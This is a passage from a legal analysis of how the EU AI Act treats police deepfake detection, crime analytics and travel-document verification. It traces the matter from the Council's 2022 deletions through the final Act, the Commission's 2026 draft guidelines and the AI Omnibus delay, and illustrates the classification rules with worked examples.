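On 16 February 2023, ten weeks after the Council adopted its position, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on laws in the federal states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police run automated analyses across the personal data they already held. The entry on crime analytics described the kind of software used for this. Hesse was using hessenDATA, a platform built on software from the American company Palantir, while Hamburg had not yet started running such analyses.

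The court found both provisions unconstitutional. It struck down Hamburg's but let Hesse keep using its own, under restrictions, until the end of September 2023 so that the state could write a new one.

The judgment rests on the right to informational self-determination, under which people can in principle decide how others use their personal data. Automated analysis interferes with this right when the police use data for a purpose other than the one they collected it for. It also interferes separately, because linking records can produce intimate knowledge about a person that none of the records contained. The court warned that the analysis may mislead the police and subject innocent people to further measures.

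How serious the interference is depends on the kind and amount of data and on the methods the law allows. An open-ended search for patterns is more serious than a simple comparison of records, and the court thought the use of self-learning systems could be particularly serious. If a law permits a serious interference, the police may use the analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only when facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. Hesse and Hamburg had set hardly any limits on data or methods, yet allowed analyses without such a danger.

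The Global Legal Post describes a similar earlier decision, in which the court struck down federal rules on data mining in anti-terrorism files and required precisely defined thresholds for such searches. So the Council could have known before it adopted the general approach that at least one constitutional court regarded data mining as a danger to fundamental rights.

The 2023 judgment is strong evidence against treating crime analytics as ordinary database work. The court saw a danger in the linking of records itself, which undermines the argument that the entry on profiling already covered the sensitive cases. The judgment therefore supports the Council's critics, although it concerned police powers in German law and not the AI Act.

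Two parts of the judgment support the Council's position. The court distinguished between analyses by their data and methods, whereas the Commission's entry put them all in one category, so there was a good case for narrowing the entry. The court also restrained the police without the AI Act, which suggests that the law can still control a use that is removed from the high-risk list.

Constitutional law determines when the police may search and what they may search for, but it does not generally require the software's maker to measure how often the program connects the wrong people or to state its accuracy in the instructions. Annex III would have added those duties in every member state, including those whose courts have never examined the technique.

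### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Chandra, Murtfeldt, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* how much worse detectors do on fakes from outside the laboratory. They ran existing detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated on social media in 2024 or that users of a detection platform had submitted. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages.

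The researchers scored the detectors by AUC, a measure of how reliably a program ranks fake items above genuine ones. Leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors and models that the researchers had trained further on the new material did better, but neither group matched the accuracy of human forensic analysts.

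A police laboratory cannot use these figures to predict how many genuine videos it would wrongly flag, because that depends on the detector and on the threshold the laboratory chooses. The figures also describe the fakes and detectors of 2024, and both have changed since. Still, the improvement after further training suggests that unrepresentative training data were part of the problem. The Act's data rules for high-risk systems addressed unrepresentative data.

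The results therefore support the critics' general view that police should not rely on untested detectors. They are weaker support for restoring the separate entry, because both institutions kept point 6(d), which covers detectors that police use on evidence. Point 6(d) does not cover screening before an investigation, where a mistake can lead officers to ignore a genuine recording of a crime.

The Council has the stronger argument on deepfake detection. Although the detectors were unreliable, the Council's deletion left the most consequential police use on the list.

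### Errors in checking travel documents

The dispute over travel document checks depends on how often the software is wrong, but neither the Council's deletion nor the Parliament's amendment included an error rate. Judging the dispute would require both the share of forgeries that the software accepts, which matters mainly for border security, and the share of genuine documents that it rejects, which matters for the rights of travellers.

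Even a small rate of false alarms can affect many people, because few travellers carry forged papers. In an invented example, 100,000 people cross a border, 50 of them with forged passports. A scanner catches 45 of the forgeries and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the genuine passports. It flags about 545 people, about 500 of whom have genuine passports.

The harm to those 500 depends on the second check. If an officer examines the passport under a lamp and lets the traveller through after two minutes, the harm is slight, and the Council's apparent view of the scanner as a technical aid is reasonable. That view is less reasonable if nobody at the border can examine the document properly, or if officers tend to trust the machine. The human oversight requirement, which applied only to high-risk systems, was meant to address that tendency.

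The Commission's entry also combined checking passports with checking "supporting documentation", which is a rather different task. A scanner can compare a modern passport's standard security features with a known specimen. Supporting documentation might include a birth certificate from a country at war, where local offices use different forms and stamps and no reliable specimen exists. A false alarm is probably more likely with such a document, and an asylum seeker may have no other proof of identity.

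The Council's case is stronger for passports at an ordinary border crossing than for supporting papers in an asylum claim. The Council could have split the entry and kept the part on supporting papers. The Parliament did not split it either, but its wording on evidence in asylum and visa applications would have protected the people with the most to lose from a false alarm.

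## June 2023 to December 2026: what the final Act kept and when it applies

The provisional deal that ended the trilogues on 8 December 2023 left crime analytics and travel-document verification off the high-risk list, although the Parliament had wanted both on it. Deepfake detection, which neither side had defended, was also left off. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 and the Council in May. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024.

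The negotiators did not explain in the Act's recitals why they left the two entries out. Comparing the final text with the 2023 positions gives a rough idea of what each side won. The Parliament's entry on border surveillance survived in a broader form, which covers systems that detect, recognise or identify people in migration, asylum or border control, "with the exception of the verification of travel documents". Without that exception, the entry might have put passport checks back on the list, because they help to establish who a traveller is.

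The Parliament also kept its wording on evidence in asylum and visa applications, but it lost the entry on forecasting migration. In the final Act, its ban on predictive policing covers only predictions about individuals that rely solely on profiling or personality traits. The two sides compromised on registration, so providers of police, migration and border systems have to register them, but in a non-public part of the EU database.

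The Protect Not Surveil coalition, whose members include Access Now and EDRi, concluded in March 2024 that the Act failed migrants. It objected to the separate, more lenient rules for police and migration authorities, and complained that the high-risk list left out fingerprint scanners and tools for forecasting migration. As in 2022 and 2023, the campaigners' main concerns were about issues other than the Council's three deletions.

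### The final entries

Points 6 and 7 of Annex III now contain nine uses. The police entries are:

- 6(a): assessing the risk that a person will become a victim of crime
- 6(b): polygraphs and similar tools
- 6(c): evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution
- 6(d): assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend, if the assessment does not rely solely on profiling, and assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour
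- 6(e): profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

The migration entries cover polygraphs (7(a)), assessing the risk that a person entering the EU poses (7(b)), helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications (7(c)), and detecting or identifying people (7(d)). The lettering has changed since 2021, when 6(c) covered deepfake detection and 7(c) covered travel documents.

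| Original entry | In the final Act | Closest remaining entry |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detection by police | No entry | 6(c), if police are evaluating evidence |
| Crime analytics | No entry | 6(e), if the software profiles people |
| Travel-document verification | No entry, and an express exception in 7(d) | 7(c), if the check is part of an asylum, visa or residence application |

The scope of the remaining entries depends on interpretation. The most detailed reading so far is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, more than three months later than expected. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the public could comment until 23 July. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. As the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte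 points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The Council's accessory test, which spared listed systems whose output hardly mattered, became a more detailed exemption. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

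- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already completed, such as the grammar of a finished decision.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or translating an interview.

The exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the decision. The European Commission gives the example of visa office software that does procedural work, such as scanning applications, filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates. If the software also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it begins to shape the assessment and loses the exemption.

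The Commission wants providers to read the conditions narrowly. A provider cannot escape the requirements merely by adding a human reviewer, or by splitting a product into modules that look harmless separately but together influence a decision. The provider makes the initial assessment, but it must record its reasons and register the system. A supervisor can later overrule the assessment and fine the provider for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules.

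A system that performs profiling never qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status. Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, behaviour or movements. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because an evaluation has to involve some prediction, assessment or judgement.

The exclusion follows from the purpose of the exemption, because a program's evaluation of a suspect is already part of the judgement, and the officer may simply adopt it. But the rule on profiling only removes the exemption from systems already on the list and does not add systems to it. This limit makes little difference for police software because point 6(e) lists profiling itself, which makes every system under that entry high-risk without exception.

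The three deleted uses now carry fewer obligations than uses that are on the high-risk list but qualify for an exemption. The provider of an exempted system still has to document its assessment and register the product, while the provider of a passport scanner that matches no entry on the list has to do neither.

### A detector run on a video offered as evidence

Suppose a robbery suspect gives detectives a video that shows him at a wedding on the evening of the crime, and the police laboratory runs a deepfake detector on it. The detector is high-risk. The European Commission places forensic software that checks images, sound or video for manipulation under point 6(c), and mentions deepfakes by name. The exemption is unlikely to apply, because a finding on whether the video is genuine bears on the substance of the case.

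The answer is the same if the police hire a private laboratory, since the entry covers systems used on their behalf. It is probably also the same if a criminal court runs the detector, because the Commission counts such courts as law enforcement authorities for this purpose. The entry does not cover a social network that scans uploads for its own purposes.

A detector designed for newsrooms is a harder case. The provider's instructions, technical documents and advertising determine the product's intended purpose. If the police buy one and use it on evidence, they may have changed that purpose, and would then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The European Commission adds, in the general part of the draft, that a clause excluding high-risk uses does not protect a provider whose marketing promotes those uses.

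It is also unclear at what stage of a case the entry applies. The Commission limits it to an open investigation or prosecution, but also includes authenticity checks made before in-depth investigations or arrests. Neither description clearly covers officers who test a viral video to decide whether to open a case.

The deletion made a difference to one of the Commission's own examples, software that police use to sort suspected child abuse images into new material, known material and deepfakes so that investigators know what to examine first. The European Commission puts this software outside point 6(c) because it filters material and does not evaluate evidence. The deleted 2021 entry covered deepfake detection by police whether or not the material was evidence, so it would probably have included this tool. If the software misclassifies a photograph of a real child as a deepfake, investigators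 may get to it too late. The Commission leaves open that such a tool could fall under another entry, such as the one on potential victims.

### A tool that links phone and travel records

If an analyst investigating a smuggling ring loads call records, ferry bookings and border crossings into one program, whether that program is high-risk under the Act depends mainly on what it produces.

Software that only joins records and lets an analyst search them is probably not high-risk. The European Commission excludes linking data, reconstructing timelines and searching knowledge graphs (databases of connections between people, places and things) from the entry on evidence. It also excludes a "crime-linkage system" from the entry on profiling. This system compares police reports, including descriptions of suspects and socio-demographic indicators, and suggests which offences the same person may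 have committed. The Commission apparently excludes it because its output concerns a series of crimes rather than a particular individual. The system closely resembles what the 2021 entry called crime analytics, although that entry applied only to analytics concerning natural persons.

If the program instead ranks named people by how likely they are to belong to the ring, it profiles them, so it is high-risk under point 6(e) and the provider cannot use the exemption. The Commission reaches the same conclusion about a system that analyses people's posts and online networks to flag users for possible extremist affiliation.

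Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has banned predicting that a named person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not apply when software supports a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Software used this way is high-risk under point 6(d).

The result that an analyst may want most falls between the plain search and the ranking. It is a phone, previously unknown to the police, that crossed the border six times with a suspect's phone. This can be described as a fact in the records or as an evaluation of somebody's movements, which is part of the definition of profiling. The Commission's examples support both descriptions. In its view, a tool that finds suspicious patterns in bank transfers does not profile people, even if someone can later connect the transfers to them, but the tool may become high-risk once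 it uses names and account numbers to build individual profiles.

The smuggling program probably profiles people if it picks out the phone's owner as someone to investigate. Phone and travel records concern identifiable people from the start, and suggesting that someone is an accomplice goes beyond listing crossings. A provider could still cite the crime-linkage example and argue that it sells a map of connections and the analyst draws the conclusions. The classification will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice or a supervisor decides such a case.

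The Act does not apply to a program that only an intelligence service uses, exclusively for national security. If the police use it too, the provider has to classify it like any other police system.

### A passport scanner at a border gate

The passport scanner at an automatic gate is the clearest of the three examples. It checks the chip, the inks and whether someone has "morphed" the photograph by blending two faces so that two people can use the same passport. The scanner is not high-risk, because point 7(d) expressly excludes the verification of travel documents.

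Most gates also compare the traveller's face with the photograph in the chip. This is biometric verification, a one-to-one comparison to confirm that people are who they claim to be, and the European Commission does not regard it as high-risk either. The Commission takes the same view of checking that the face in front of the camera is live and not a mask or a printed picture, if the check serves only to protect that comparison. But if the gate also searches for the face in a criminal database, it identifies people remotely and becomes high-risk under point 1 of Annex III. If it gives the traveller a risk score, point 7(b) applies.

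The exception for travel documents applies only to point 7(d). A consulate that runs the same checks on a passport as a step in deciding a visa application is using a high-risk system under point 7(c). The Commission lists checks for morphing, inks, copied signatures and chip validity among its examples for point 7(c) too, and thinks they should generally not benefit from the exemption. The exception also does not apply when police examine a suspected forgery for a prosecution, because software that detects altered documents falls under the entry on evidence.

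A company that markets one scanner to both border guards and consulates therefore has to meet the high-risk requirements for that product, and travellers at the gate would benefit from the same testing. The requirements do not apply to a version sold only for border gates, which gives providers a reason to describe their products narrowly.

Point 7(c) also covers many of the most worrying uses affected by the original deletion, such as software that tests an asylum seeker's birth certificate. So the Parliament lost its separate entry but kept protection for applicants. It is less clear whether point 7(c) applies when a scanner flags someone at the gate who then asks for asylum. The scan was part of an ordinary border check, but an official may later use the result to judge the claim.

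### Data-protection law

Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police work, applies whenever police use any of these tools on personal data, whether or not the tool is on the high-risk list. It forbids fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, unless a law authorises them and the person can at least obtain human intervention. Police must also assess the impact of processing beforehand if it is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Ordinary passport checks generally come under the General Data Protection Regulation, which contains similar duties.

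These rules cover the linking of phone and travel records, including the plain search that probably falls outside the AI Act. They are less useful against a faulty product because they mainly bind the authority that uses the data. A company that only sells the software has no duty under them to declare how often the software is wrong. The rule on automated decisions also offers little protection if an officer formally decides but routinely accepts the software's answer.

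### The 2026 amendment and the dates

None of the high-risk requirements applies yet. Those for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the AI Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027. According to the Council's text, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that it entered into force on 27 July and that the delay covers AI in law enforcement.

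The amendment appears to have left the wording of points 6 and 7 unchanged, so it affects only when the three deletions start to matter. Until December 2027, neither a deepfake detector bought for a police evidence laboratory nor a passport scanner bought for a border gate has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The bans in Article 5 and the data-protection rules already apply.

Systems already in use have later deadlines. Providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, unless a significant design change makes the duties apply sooner. AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases have until 31 December 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027. A tool that a police force installs in 2027, shortly before the new rules begin, might run for more than two years without meeting them. In the draft guidelines,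 the European Commission still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems, so whether tools installed after that date get the extra time depends on whether the amendment moved the cut-off too.

### How the Commission can change the list

The three uses could return to the high-risk list without a new law. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The use must fall within an existing area, as all three do, and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The 2021 proposal set the same conditions.

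The Commission can also remove a use from the list, as the Council had proposed. It can do so only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. Article 7 sets a stricter standard for removals than the Council visibly applied to its own deletions in 2022. The Commission must review the list every year and can also amend the conditions of the Article 6(3) exemption.

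Crime analytics is probably the easiest of the three to restore. The Commission could list software that links people to suspects without evaluating their characteristics, and cite the German Constitutional Court's finding that linking records can itself endanger rights. But it would have to explain why its draft guidelines placed crime-linkage systems outside the list.

Travel document checks would be harder to add. The Parliament and the Council wrote the exception for them into the Act, and a delegated act cannot change the essential elements of a law. A government that opposed the change could argue in court that the exception is essential. The Council could also block any of the three additions if a qualified majority of member states objected to the delegated act.
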